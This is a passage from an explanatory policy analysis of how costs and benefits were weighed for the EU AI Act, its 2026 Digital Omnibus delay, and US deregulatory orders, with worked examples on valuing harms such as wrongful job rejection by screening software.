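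This test protects companies as well as the public, because the Charter includes a freedom to conduct a business. Officials would ask whether the job-screening audits restrict vendors more than is needed to prevent discrimination, and whether spot checks would work equally well. The net cost of $40 million would be relevant but not enough to decide either question.

### Five options

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) compares five options with a baseline of no general EU law on AI. The table gives the estimated yearly costs in 2025 and the Commission's rating of how well each option would protect safety and fundamental rights.

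| Option | Compliance and paperwork | Verification | Protection compared with no law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary label | €0 to €3 billion, all voluntary | €0 | No better |
| 2. Separate rules for particular sectors | Not estimated | Not estimated | Partly better |
| 3. Requirements for high-risk systems | €100 million to €500 million | About €100 million | Better |
| 3+. Option 3 plus voluntary codes for other systems | As option 3, plus voluntary costs that could bring it to €3 billion | Slightly over €100 million | Better |
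| 4. The same requirements for all AI systems | About €3 billion | €1 billion to €3 billion | Much better |

The baseline probably makes the law look more expensive than it was. The Commission calculated the costs as if there would be no national AI laws, but it expected member states to pass their own if the EU did nothing. Firms would then have faced similar or higher costs, possibly under conflicting rules. A footnote cites an estimate by the European Parliament's researchers that a common EU framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP by 2030, compared with separate national action. The Commission sensibly left this figure out of its table of benefits, since it is hundreds of times the estimated cost and depends on much broader assumptions.

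### How officials calculated the costs

An outside study supplied the cost estimates, using the Standard Cost Model, which many governments use to measure red tape. The analyst lists the tasks a rule creates, estimates how long each will take, and multiplies the hours by a wage. This study took its times from a German government table and used the EU average wage in information and communication, €32 an hour. Dividing the costs by that wage gives the hours of work they represent:

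| Requirement | Cost per system | Equivalent hours | Treatment in the estimate per high-risk system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable data | €2,763 | 86 | Included |
| Documentation | €4,390 | 137 | Included |
| Information for users | €3,627 | 113 | Included |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | 243 | Left out, because users pay |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | 335 | Left out, because vendors must make products that work anyway |

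The European Commission deducted 36.67 percent from the sum of the three included costs for work that firms would do without the law:

(€2,763 + €4,390 + €3,627) × (1 − 0.3667) ≈ €6,800

It rounded this to between €6,000 and €7,000 per system. The deduction is a rough guess. The study assumed that firms in the best-prepared sector would already do at most half of the required work, and it assumed a smaller share for sectors that use less digital technology. Some companies objected that €32 an hour was too low, and the Commission answered that those companies operated in the EU's more advanced economies. At €48 an hour, every cost in the table would be 50% higher.

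To get a total for the whole EU, the Commission assumed that an average AI system cost €170,000 to develop, and calculated that compliance would add roughly 4 to 5 percent. (€6,000 to €7,000 is actually between 3.5 and 4.1 percent of €170,000.) It applied this to the higher of two forecasts of AI investment in 2025:

€65 billion × 4 to 5 percent ≈ €3 billion for all AI systems

€3 billion × 5 to 15 percent ≈ €100 million to €500 million for high-risk systems

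The assumed development cost of €170,000 per system came from three commercial web pages about the price of AI projects. At that cost, an investment of €65 billion pays for about 380,000 systems, of which 19,000 to 57,000 would be high-risk. Doubling the assumed development cost would halve both the number of systems and the total cost.

The Commission had even less evidence for its estimate of the share of high-risk systems. It acknowledged that lawmakers had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses. It reasoned that the category was meant for exceptional circumstances and so should include no more than 5 to 15 percent of all systems.

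Verification adds another €3,000 to €7,500 for each system that an independent certifier must review. The Commission's proposal required this review only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, and for AI in products that already needed outside checks. The Commission assumed that these made up about 5 percent of all AI systems, for a total of around €100 million. Vendors of job-screening software would check their own compliance, a weaker requirement than the yearly audits in the invented example.

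The Commission called its totals maximums, although they leave out several costs. Users would pay €5,000 to €8,000 a year to oversee a high-risk system if its use required oversight. If each of the 19,000 to 57,000 systems had one such user, oversight would cost about €100 million to €460 million a year, roughly as much as the compliance costs in the official total. Each member state would also need between 1 and 25 enforcement staff, or up to 675 across the EU, but the assessment does not estimate their cost. In other ways, the estimate is too high. At the lower forecast of €30 billion in AI investment, compliance would have cost only €60 million to €225 million.

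### Benefits without figures

The table of benefits in the annex has four rows and no numbers:

| Benefit | Who gains | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights | Citizens | Not quantifiable |
| Higher trust and legal certainty in AI | Businesses | Not directly quantifiable |
| Higher uptake | Businesses | Not directly quantifiable |
| More beneficial applications | Citizens | Not quantifiable |

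The European Commission used "not quantifiable" for amounts that were impossible to calculate, such as the economic value of avoiding violations of fundamental rights. It used "not directly quantifiable" for amounts it could in theory calculate with far more data or many assumptions. It therefore considered both gains to businesses calculable in theory and both gains to citizens impossible to calculate.

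The Commission was too pessimistic about valuing safety. Governments routinely put a money value on preventing deaths and injuries, but the Commission lacked an estimate of how many accidents the law would prevent. Part of the gain in fundamental rights can also be valued in money, since a job applicant loses wages when biased software wrongly rejects them. The unfairness itself is harder to value, but combining it with safety in one row let officials treat both as impossible to value.

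The costs table also leaves its column for citizens and consumers blank, although the Commission conceded in the same annex that firms might pass some of their costs on to citizens. In the main text it went further and wrote that developers would eventually pass on any cost to the users of their systems, who are often businesses with customers of their own. Even if consumers paid the whole €600 million for compliance and verification, it would come to about €1.30 a year for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents. A cost that small and widely spread wouldn't have changed the recommendation, but leaving it out made the law look like a burden on business alone.

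The assessment covers social effects in about a page. The Commission expected wider use of AI to destroy some jobs, create others and change many more, and it couldn't say whether the overall effect would be positive. It expected better training data to reduce discrimination in hiring and career management, which would help disadvantaged groups. It also expected benefits in health, education and support for people with disabilities, because people would use AI more if they trusted it.

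An annex then discusses the affected rights one by one, including privacy, non-discrimination, free expression and the right to a fair trial. It covers workers and children separately, saying that workers would gain from requirements on recruitment and monitoring software, and children from safer design and a ban on AI that manipulates them in harmful ways. The annex also discusses how the law would restrict the freedoms of companies and researchers, and concludes that the restrictions are proportionate under every option except option 4. It doesn't estimate how many workers or children are harmed by biased or unsafe AI, and it gives no breakdown by income.

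Distribution had more influence on the choice of which systems to regulate. Officials classified uses as high-risk by the severity and likelihood of harm, considering how many people a system could affect, how much those people depended on the result, and whether they could undo the damage. They included recruitment software partly because workers are vulnerable relative to employers and an adverse decision can seriously damage a career. This resembles Voorhoeve's view that the strength of each person's claim matters as well as the number of claims. For credit scoring, however, the Commission exempted small-scale operators that developed systems for their own use. It considered the harm most serious when large lenders relied on the scores, but these requirements would not protect someone refused a loan by an exempt lender.

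### Choosing without a net total

The European Commission rated each option from zero to three plus signs on four objectives (safe AI that respects rights, legal certainty, better enforcement and a single EU market) and on efficiency, coherence and proportionality. Option 4, which covered all AI systems, rated highest for protecting people and for enforcement. The Commission rejected it as disproportionate because it would cost far more "with no or only small additional benefits". That may well be right, since option 4 would have covered a lot of harmless industrial software, but the Commission's conclusion is a judgment about the size of benefits that it described in the same assessment as impossible to calculate.

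The Commission preferred option 3+ to option 3 because its voluntary codes might increase trust in the systems that the law left unregulated. It rated the two options the same on protecting people, legal certainty and enforcement, and differently only on the objective of a single market.

Under the efficiency criterion, the Commission was supposed to compare benefits with costs. It had no figures for benefits, so it sometimes assumed that they would justify the costs. It argued that a voluntary label had no net cost because firms would adopt it only if they gained from it. It also argued that separate rules for particular sectors would be cost-effective because lawmakers would impose significant costs only if the benefits were worth the effort, an assumption that an impact assessment is meant to test.

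The Commission stated its priorities most plainly in a remark about recruitment software. It imagined a product that would be profitable only if the vendor didn't have to prevent it from discriminating against women, and wrote that non-discrimination should then prevail over the loss of economic activity. This argument doesn't depend on the size of the lost profit or on what the women would pay to avoid discrimination. It therefore avoids the bias toward richer people that affects an unweighted total, without using distributional weights.

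The principle that rights come before profits gives little guidance on how much protection to require. The Commission accepted that checks by independent certifiers would protect fundamental rights more effectively than checks by the vendors themselves, but it decided against requiring independent checks for all high-risk systems. On its own assumptions, that requirement would have cost €150 million to €450 million if 15 percent of systems were high-risk, three times as much as the checks it proposed. Both versions of the law put rights first, so someone still had to decide whether the extra protection was worth the extra cost.

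### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's two opinions

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal quality panel, gave the first draft of the impact assessment a negative opinion after a meeting on 16 December 2020. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), which includes both of the Board's verdicts, lists three significant shortcomings. The draft was unclear about how the law would fit with other plans, especially new rules on liability. It didn't explain what the options contained. It also didn't show how large the costs would be for regulated systems, or whether those costs could keep small firms out of the market.

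The Board's detailed comments on impacts mostly concerned costs. It asked for more on fixed costs, the effect on competition, costs to public authorities, and the risk that companies would develop some high-risk systems outside Europe. It also asked the drafters to justify the list of banned practices and define success, which helped clarify what the law was meant to protect. But it did not ask how many people AI systems were harming or how much of that harm each option would prevent.

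The Board gave a revised draft a positive opinion in March 2021. Its one remaining criticism was that officials hadn't justified their cost figures or shown where they came from, which left it unclear whether small firms and new entrants would face prohibitive costs. It attached the table of benefits without mentioning that every amount was missing.

This emphasis doesn't match what the Commission heard from the public. Its 2020 consultation drew 1,215 replies, 406 of them from citizens and 352 from companies and business groups. About 90 percent of respondents considered possible violations of fundamental rights an important concern. Of the 408 longer position papers that officials analyzed, 84 percent didn't mention the costs of regulation among their three main topics. The Commission later held a more technical consultation on its outline of the options, and most participants were companies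 or business associations (83 of 130). Seven were EU citizens and five were consumer organizations.

The Board's questions improved the analysis of small firms. The European Commission reported that average annual value added was €174,000 for small and medium-sized firms, €69,000 for very small firms (those with fewer than ten employees), and €71.6 million for large companies. Compliance for one high-risk system would therefore cost an average small or medium-sized firm about 4 percent of its annual value added, and a very small firm up to 10 percent. An outside review could raise the figure for the very small firm to 21 percent. For a large company, compliance and review together would cost about 0.02 percent.

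The Commission expected small firms to benefit from free advice, lower certification fees and "regulatory sandboxes", in which they could test products under official supervision. It couldn't put a value on this help and conceded that the help wouldn't offset all the costs. It stated that the requirements would not stop small firms from entering the market. More convincingly, it accepted in a passage added at the Board's request that the costs might discourage some of them, depending on the market.

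### The dispute over compliance costs

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, published estimates much higher than the official ones. It put the cost of the AI Act at 17 percent of all AI spending, or more than €30 billion by 2025, and at up to €400,000 for a small firm with one high-risk product. Headlines repeated the total. CEPS, the Brussels research institute that had led the outside study behind the official estimates, responded in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the think tank had misused its work.

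The 17 percent is the cost of all five requirements (€29,277) divided by €170,000. CEPS objected that it applies only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10 percent of the total, and only to firms that do none of the required work already. The think tank had probably multiplied 17 percent by all forecast AI investment from 2021 to 2025. The higher forecast in the Commission's assessment adds up to €182 billion for those years, and 17 percent of that is indeed about €31 billion. The table shows what remains after each of CEPS's corrections:

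| Calculation | 2021–2025 | 2025 alone |
|---|---|---|
| 17 percent of all AI investment | €31 billion | €11 billion |
| Only the 10 percent of systems that are high-risk | €3.1 billion | €1.1 billion |
| Minus work that firms would do anyway (36.67 percent) | €2.0 billion | €0.7 billion |
| The Commission's estimate | | €0.1 billion to €0.5 billion |

CEPS was right that €30 billion is a gross exaggeration. But the corrected figure for 2025 is still above the top of the Commission's range, mainly because the Commission left out the costs of human oversight and robustness. Leaving out robustness is reasonable, since few customers would buy software that doesn't work, but the omission of human oversight is harder to defend because the law would require it and somebody would have to pay for it.

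The think tank had a stronger case on small firms. Vendors of high-risk systems need a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for controlling how they develop and test their products. CEPS estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. The think tank had apparently added the upper set-up estimate to the annual maintenance cost. CEPS pointed out that a firm bears the full cost only if it has no such system, and that the cost falls for new products once one is in place. The Commission excluded the set-up cost from its estimate, arguing that companies selling high-risk AI generally have a system or would need one to win customers.

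That assumption fits a maker of medical devices much better than a start-up selling recruitment software. For a start-up, even the lowest estimate exceeds the €170,000 the Commission assumed for developing the AI system and is nearly three times the yearly value added of an average firm with fewer than ten employees. The Board had asked about this kind of barrier. The estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 is therefore plausible for an established company but far too low for some new ones.

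The European Commission's range would also be too low if more AI systems counted as high-risk than it assumed. Its plan allowed additions to the list of high-risk uses after the law took effect, following a new impact assessment. If 18 percent of systems were high-risk, for example, the same method would give about €540 million in compliance costs for 2025.

Parliament and the member states changed the law before adopting it in 2024. They exempted some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks in the high-risk areas, which should reduce the number of systems covered. They also added duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The 2021 assessment includes no estimate of the costs or benefits of these duties.

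Nobody seems to have measured what firms spend on complying with the high-risk requirements. The first of these were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. When officials weighed that delay, they had the 2021 cost forecasts but no figure for the harm the requirements would prevent.

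## Counting the protection lost when AI rules are delayed or repealed

A government that counts a protection as a benefit when it makes a rule should count losing that protection as a cost when it weakens, delays or repeals the rule. Economists call this loss forgone benefits. Both the benefit and the loss are measured against a baseline. While the job-screening audits are only a proposal, the baseline has no audits, and adopting them would gain applicants $80 million a year. Once the audits are in force, the baseline includes them, and applicants would lose that $80 million a year if they were repealed. The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* points out that American judges have told agencies to weigh costs and benefits evenhandedly.

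The two amounts need not match exactly. Vendors can't recover what they have already spent on setting up the audits, so repeal may save less than $120 million. Applicants used to the protection may also want more than $20 to give it up. But the loss should appear somewhere in the sum, and leaving it out changes the result a lot:

| What the analyst counts | Vendors, $ million a year | Applicants, $ million a year | Total for repeal |
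|---|---|---|---|
| Savings only | +120 | Left out | +120 |
| Both sides, ordinary dollars | +120 | −80 | +40 |
| Both sides, 2023 weights, owners keep the savings | +30 | −141 | −111 |

In ordinary dollars, repeal still has a net benefit, but it is only a third of the reported $120 million. The larger problem is that the first row would show $120 million whatever the applicants lost, even if the protection were worth $50 to each of them and repeal destroyed $200 million of benefits. Every rule costs something, so an analysis that counts only savings will always favor repeal.

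The third row depends on who gets the savings, and those people may not be the ones who paid for the audits. Suppose the vendors had passed the cost on to employers' customers through higher prices. If competition is weak, the vendors could keep prices high after repeal, and the savings would go to owners with incomes of $200,000.

### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

The European Commission faced this problem on 19 November 2025, when it proposed amendments to the AI Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a bill that amends several laws at once. Two European standards bodies had missed an August 2025 deadline for the technical standards that show companies how to comply, and many member states had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the law.

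The Commission therefore wanted to tie the high-risk requirements to the arrival of standards or other guidance. The requirements for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, due on 2 August 2026, would instead apply six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards or guidance were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the final date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

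The proposal would also end companies' duty to make sure that their staff understand AI, and would instead have the Commission and member states encourage such training. Companies that sell a system for use in a high-risk area, but decide that the system itself is not high-risk, would no longer have to list it in a public database. Firms slightly too big to count as small or medium-sized would get simpler paperwork. The EU's AI Office would take over supervision of many systems from national authorities. More companies could use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, which might increase protection for job applicants rather than weaken it.

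### How staff calculated the savings

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), numbered SWD(2025) 836, puts the savings at €297.2 million to €433.2 million a year:

| Change | Calculation | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of the high-risk rules | 34 percent of €200 million to €600 million | €68 million to €204 million |
| No duty on firms to train staff | 222,750 firms × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
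| Simpler paperwork for mid-sized firms | 1,250 firms × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| No registration of exempted systems | 1,485 firms × €100 | €148,500 |
| Supervision by the AI Office | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million |

Staff conceded that there were no reliable figures for compliance costs because most of the law didn't yet apply. To assess the delay, they took the 2021 forecast of compliance and verification costs and estimated how much higher those costs would be without standards.

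The 34 percent comes from a survey of companies that had volunteered to comply early, which drew 44 responses. On this question, 20 percent expected costs to rise by more than 80 percent, 13.33 percent expected a rise of 50 to 80 percent, 26.67 percent expected 20 to 50 percent, and the rest gave no figure. Those percentages are possible only if 15 or 30 companies answered. Staff didn't explain the average, but it matches a calculation that uses 80, 65 and 35 percent for the three groups and zero for everyone else:

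(0.20 × 80) + (0.1333 × 65) + (0.2667 × 35) ≈ 34

Counting only the companies that gave a figure would raise the average to about 57 percent and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million a year, so the staff estimate is cautious in that respect. But the staff listed the saving as recurring, although the delay is temporary. At their annual rates, a 16-month delay would save €91 million to €272 million in total.

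The training duty accounts for between half and three-quarters of the total. About 36 percent of companies in the survey estimated their extra costs at up to €10,000 a year. Staff cut this to €1,000 because large companies were overrepresented and many firms would train people anyway. Those are fair reasons to lower the figure, but if the cost were €200 per firm, the saving would fall by about €178 million.

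### How staff treated the people affected

Staff gave no figure for lost protection to match any of the savings. They discussed the effects on the public in about a page. They wrote that the delay could slightly postpone the law's social benefits, but expected no change in its effects on safety because the same systems would face the same requirements. They accepted that people would have to wait longer for protection of their fundamental rights and judged that this "appears proportionate".

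The staff argued that applying the rules on time might be practically impossible or extremely costly, which would restrict companies' freedom to conduct a business. They weighed this freedom against other rights, as the EU's legal test requires, but did not estimate how many people would go unprotected. The proposal itself went further, stating that the amendments were not expected to change the law's impact on fundamental rights at all. This is hard to reconcile with the staff's own account of a delay.

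In the invented example, a 16-month delay would save the vendors $160 million and cost applicants about $107 million. Around 5,300 people would wrongly lose a job during the delay. The Commission had no figure comparable to the $20 per applicant because it had said in its 2021 assessment that the benefits to citizens were impossible to quantify. If officials describe a benefit only in words when they make a law, they can easily leave it out again when they postpone the law.

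Officials could still have worked out how large the loss of protection would have to be to outweigh the savings. The 2021 assumptions imply 19,000 to 57,000 high-risk systems, so the delay saves about €3,600 a year per system. If a typical system judged 1,000 people a year, the delay would cost more than it saved once a year of protection was worth more than €3.60 to each of them. Including the ordinary compliance costs that firms also avoid raises the threshold to about €14. Nobody knows the average number of people per system, but officials could have asked the companies.

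### Why the Commission did no impact assessment

The Commission called the amendments technical and argued that there were no policy options an impact assessment could meaningfully compare. It pointed instead to the staff document and to its consultations, including a panel of 106 small firms and a call for evidence that drew 513 responses.

The claim about options is weak. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that the Commission's own toolbox requires an assessment when there is a choice between alternative policies. Interested parties were proposing several. A technology trade association wanted fixed dates instead of dates that depended on standards, telecoms companies wanted a full year after the standards were ready, and consumer groups opposed the delay. An assessment could have compared these proposals with on-time application backed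 by better guidance.

The Commission's better argument on the substance was that the standards and authorities were not ready. Standards are voluntary, but without them companies have to work out for themselves what compliance means, and without authorities nobody checks. Rules applied under those conditions might have protected people less than the 2021 assessment expected, in which case the delay also cost less. If the audits protected applicants only half as well in their first 16 months, the delay would cost them $53 million instead of $107 million. The standards were late, and only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated that month).

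But this argument needs an estimate of how much protection the rules would have given without standards. Staff concluded "proportionate" from "costly" without making one. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* describes the savings estimates as one-sided and warns that negative effects could outweigh the savings.

Some of those effects could outlast the delay. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, points out that systems already on the market when the rules start may escape the full requirements unless their makers substantially modify them. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027. If tools launched during the delay screened a quarter of applicants for four more years, those applicants would lose another $80 million of protection, nearly doubling applicants' total loss from the delay.

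### The Ombudsman's inquiry into an earlier omnibus

The Commission had already skipped an impact assessment for its first omnibus, proposed in February 2025, which cut companies' duties to report on sustainability and to check their supply chains for abuses. Campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. In late November 2025, days after the AI proposal, she found maladministration in the Commission's handling of that omnibus and two other urgent proposals, because it had cited urgency to depart from its Better Regulation rules without adequate justification. She asked it to apply the rules in a predictable, consistent and non-arbitrary way.

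The finding is not binding, and it concerned procedure, so it doesn't settle whether the cuts were a good idea. It also doesn't apply directly to the AI omnibus, where the Commission relied mainly on the argument that the amendments were technical. The Commission's new procedure of April 2026 requires an analysis within three months of an urgent proposal. That analysis can inform Parliament and the member states, but it comes too late to change which options the Commission considered. It could also repeat the flaw in the AI document if staff again counted only savings.

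### The law as adopted

Parliament and the member states adopted the amendments as a regulation dated 8 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, less than a week before the original deadline. The new deadlines are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

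The lawmakers partly reversed the two changes that critics disliked most. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), firms must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The €222.75 million saving was based on firms having no duty to take such measures, so part of that saving has been lost.

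Companies must also still register systems they have exempted from the high-risk category, though EDRi reports that they no longer have to publish their reasons or the countries where they sell them. Deleting the registration requirement entirely would have saved 1,485 firms €100 each. But regulators and researchers would have lost the only public record of which companies had exempted themselves, and on almost any valuation that loss looks larger than the savings.

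The lawmakers also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The staff document doesn't cover these bans, so the final law adds protections that nobody counted as well as losing others. Critics of regulation were also unhappy with the result. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and thinks Brussels only gave itself more time. If that is right, most of the savings are postponed costs.

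### A budget for costs

The United States has gone further by making cost savings a target. Executive Order 14192, which also revoked the 2023 circular, requires agencies to offset the costs of any new rule by eliminating the costs of at least ten existing ones, as far as the law permits. For fiscal year 2025, it required the total added cost of all new rules to be significantly less than zero.

This budget does not count benefits. Suppose an agency adopted the job-screening audits, which cost $120 million a year, and repealed ten old rules that each cost $12 million and brought $30 million in benefits. The budget would show no change, although the public would have gained $80 million of protection and lost $300 million. An agency that repealed the audits would get $120 million of credit whether they had prevented 4,000 wrongful rejections a year or none.

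Executive Order 12866 ought to prevent this, because it still requires agencies to show that a rule's benefits justify its costs, and a repeal is itself a rule. The ten-for-one requirement makes agencies look for repeals, and the estimate of forgone benefits should stop the bad ones. The EU has a milder version of the same pressure. The Commission wants to cut recurring administrative costs by €37.5 billion by the end of its term in 2029 and counts the digital omnibuses toward that target.

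OIRA's account for fiscal 2025 listed 646 deregulatory actions and five significant regulatory ones, according to an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *McLaughlin & Rozinsky on When Regulatory Metrics Disagree* (2026). *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026) reports that the administration's 2026 plan covers 702 rules and projects $1.5 trillion in cost savings, up from $211.8 billion the year before. These figures measure relief from costs, so they can't show whether the country is better off.

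### The case for treating deregulation differently

OIRA explained the administration's reasoning in memorandum M-25-36 (October 2025), arguing that procedural requirements have made rulemaking so slow that agencies struggle to repeal anything. It therefore shortened its own review, normally limited to 90 days, to a presumptive maximum of 28 days for deregulatory actions that rest on factual evidence and 14 days for repeals of rules that an agency considers unlawful on their face.

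The memorandum doesn't tell agencies to ignore lost protection. It urges them to quantify where they can, and it cites a Supreme Court decision on the need to consider all relevant factors, including benefits. But it also lists four considerations that agencies should use to support deregulation, and all of them favor repeal:

- Deregulation gives people and firms more freedom, which agencies should value in money if possible and in words if not.
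- Several repeals together may be worth more than the sum of their parts. Cheaper energy, for instance, could speed up AI innovation.
- Officials wrote the original rule under uncertainty, and experience may show that its costs exceed its benefits.
- Repeal resembles a decision not to enforce a rule, and a history of few violations may show that the rule was unnecessary.

The third point is a good reason to review any rule, if the agency also checks whether the benefits were larger than expected. The others are sound only if agencies apply them in both directions. When audits end, vendors gain freedom but applicants lose some assurance of a fair hearing, and neither has a market price. If analysts count the indirect effects of cheaper energy on the economy, they should also count the indirect effects on people who lose a job and then fall behind on rent. A lack of violations is also ambiguous,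 since vendors may have fixed their software because they expected an audit.

Stuart Shapiro, a Rutgers professor who used to work at OIRA, objects to the shorter reviews. He argues that if good analysis shows a repeal is costly, the memorandum "effectively instructs OIRA to turn a blind eye" (Yahoo News, *The Peak of Trump's Fact-Free Vendetta Against Regulation*, 2025). Four weeks may be enough to check the savings, which companies can document, but it is much less likely to be enough to reconstruct benefits that an agency has left out.

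### Leaving out benefits because they are uncertain

The clearest examples so far come from the Environmental Protection Agency. In January 2026, it stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It said its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision", according to The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026). In February, it repealed greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, and President Trump announced the repeal in front of a poster claiming $1.3 trillion in savings. The New York Law Journal (2026) cites this as a case of considering the costs of regulation but not the benefits.

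Dan Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, has been the most persistent critic. In January, he argued in Legal Planet's *Is This the End of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2026) that cost-benefit analysis without the benefits can't restrain or guide policymakers, and that the change may amount to a quiet repeal of President Reagan's original order. *Phantom Deregulatory Savings* (2026), published in November, calls the EPA's claims of huge savings a house of cards. *Regulatory Blind Spots* (2026), published later that month, argues that agencies seem blind to key benefits of the rules they are rolling back, which leads to bad decisions.

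Inside EPA's *IPI Analysis Finds Costs Of EPA's Rule Rollbacks Far Outweigh Savings* (2025) reports an estimate by the Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University that 27 environmental and energy rules the administration is delaying or repealing would have brought $153 billion a year in net benefits. This estimate can't be subtracted from the administration's $1.5 trillion because it covers different rules and is already net of costs. But it suggests that the benefits omitted from the administration's figure are large.

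Farber notes that few regulatory benefits rest on better evidence than those of cleaner air. An agency that considers them too uncertain to count would have even more reason to leave out the benefits of an AI rule, because researchers have hardly begun to measure the harm. A range would address the EPA's valid concern that a single figure can look more certain than it is, without dropping the benefits. If the audits were worth between $10 and $40 to each applicant, the net effect of repealing them would be between a gain of $80 million and a loss of $40 million a year. Leaving out the benefits to applicants gives a gain of $120 million a year, which is outside that range.

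## Ways to value harms that have no price

Protection from wrongful rejection has no market price, so an agency needs another way to estimate its value before publishing a range such as $10 to $40 per applicant. Analysts can ask people what they would pay, borrow a value from another study, use court awards, score the options without dollar values, or calculate how large the benefit would have to be to equal the cost.

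### Asking people what they would pay

A survey on the job-screening audits would first describe the benefit, a one in a thousand cut in each applicant's chance of wrongly losing a job, and a believable way of paying for it. Researchers would then offer each respondent one price, chosen at random, and ask for a yes or no, which is easier than naming a figure. Suppose 80 percent accept $10, 60 percent accept $20, 30 percent accept $40 and nobody accepts $80. Then 20 percent of people value the audits at $10 to $20, 30 percent at $20 to $40, and 30 percent at $40 to $80. Counting everyone at the bottom of their range gives a cautious average:

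0.2 × $10 + 0.3 × $20 + 0.3 × $40 = $20

Survey results depend on how well respondents understand the question. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans what they would pay to save migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answer was about $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People seemed to be supporting a good cause regardless of the number of birds. If applicants answered the same way, audits that were a tenth as effective would look about as valuable.

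Privacy is especially hard to value because people know little about what companies do with their data. The California Privacy Protection Agency also cites research suggesting that cognitive biases can lead consumers to misjudge risk.

Observing real purchases doesn't settle how much people value privacy. In the field experiment *Unwillingness to Pay for Privacy*, buyers could order a DVD from either of two online stores, one of which asked for more sensitive personal data. When that store was one euro cheaper, almost all buyers chose it. When the prices were the same, buyers used both stores equally often. An analyst could conclude that privacy is worth less than a euro, or even nothing. But buyers might also have split evenly because many hadn't noticed the difference in the data requested or hadn't thought about what it meant. Job applicants don't have this choice, because the employer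 picks the software.

Some researchers now survey people about AI products that don't exist yet. In *Privacy Concerns and Willingness to Adopt AI Products*, Brandimarte, Gutmann and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and Europe about Smart-Scan, an imaginary app that would read users' email to help them write better messages, and randomly varied the description. If the price were varied too, researchers could estimate how much cheaper an app must be before people accept a given loss of privacy, though the answers would still be about an app that nobody has used.

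### Borrowing a value, or taking one from the courts

Surveys are slow and expensive, so agencies often reuse a value from an earlier study, a practice economists call benefit transfer. The analyst finds a study of a similar harm and adjusts its result for inflation and income. Suppose researchers had found that households with incomes of $75,000 would pay $30 for the same cut in risk. If willingness to pay rises in proportion to income, the value for applicants on $50,000 is

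$30 × ($50,000 ÷ $75,000) = $20

Without this adjustment, the audits would break even instead of losing $40 million a year.

Court awards and settlements are another source. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a US government lawsuit over software that automatically rejected more than 200 older applicants, which comes to about $1,800 each. If one in ten would otherwise have got a job, that is about $18,000 per lost job, close to the $20,000 implied in the audit example. If half would have, it is less than $4,000.

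Settlements also reflect each side's wish to avoid a trial, and US law limits some awards. Under a limit Congress set in 1991, compensation for distress and punitive damages together can't exceed $300,000 per person for most kinds of job discrimination, even at the largest employers. Awards go only to people who discovered the harm and sued, and few applicants learn that software rejected them.

### Scoring the options

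Officials who don't want to value harms in money can score the options instead, but the scores still imply prices. In the earlier comparison, yearly audits were two points better than spot checks on protection and two points worse on cost, and they won when all criteria counted equally. Suppose the audits cost $120 million a year and the spot checks $30 million. By counting the criteria equally, officials would value two points of protection at $90 million a year, probably without realizing it.

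Scoring is still useful when benefits are as different as safety and privacy, because officials can see how much the result depends on their priorities. In this case the two options tie if low cost counts 1.5 times as much as the other criteria. But the choice of criteria can bias the total. For example, adding "public trust" as a fourth criterion would probably count some of the applicants' protection twice.

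### Working backwards from the cost

Break-even analysis starts with the cost, which officials usually know better than the benefit. The analyst divides it by the number of people protected and asks whether the benefit to each could plausibly be that large. The European Commission's 2021 cost estimates for the high-risk rules in the AI Act came to roughly €200 million to €600 million a year, and the EU has about 450 million residents:

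€200 million ÷ 450 million ≈ €0.44 each per year

€600 million ÷ 450 million ≈ €1.33 each per year

The rules would therefore break even if the protection were worth €1.33 a year to the average resident, or €0.44 at the lower estimate. Including the human oversight costs that the Commission left out of its total raises these figures to €2.36 and €0.67.

Few people can say whether they would pay €1.33 for less risky AI, so it helps to convert the cost into a number of victims. The table uses assumed values for each harm.

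| Assumed harm to each victim | Victims the rules must spare each year | Share of residents |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000 (such as a wrongly refused loan) | 200,000 to 600,000 | 1 in 2,250 to 1 in 750 |
| €10,000 (such as several months' lost wages) | 20,000 to 60,000 | 1 in 22,500 to 1 in 7,500 |
| €4 million (a death) | 50 to 150 | 1 in 9 million to 1 in 3 million |

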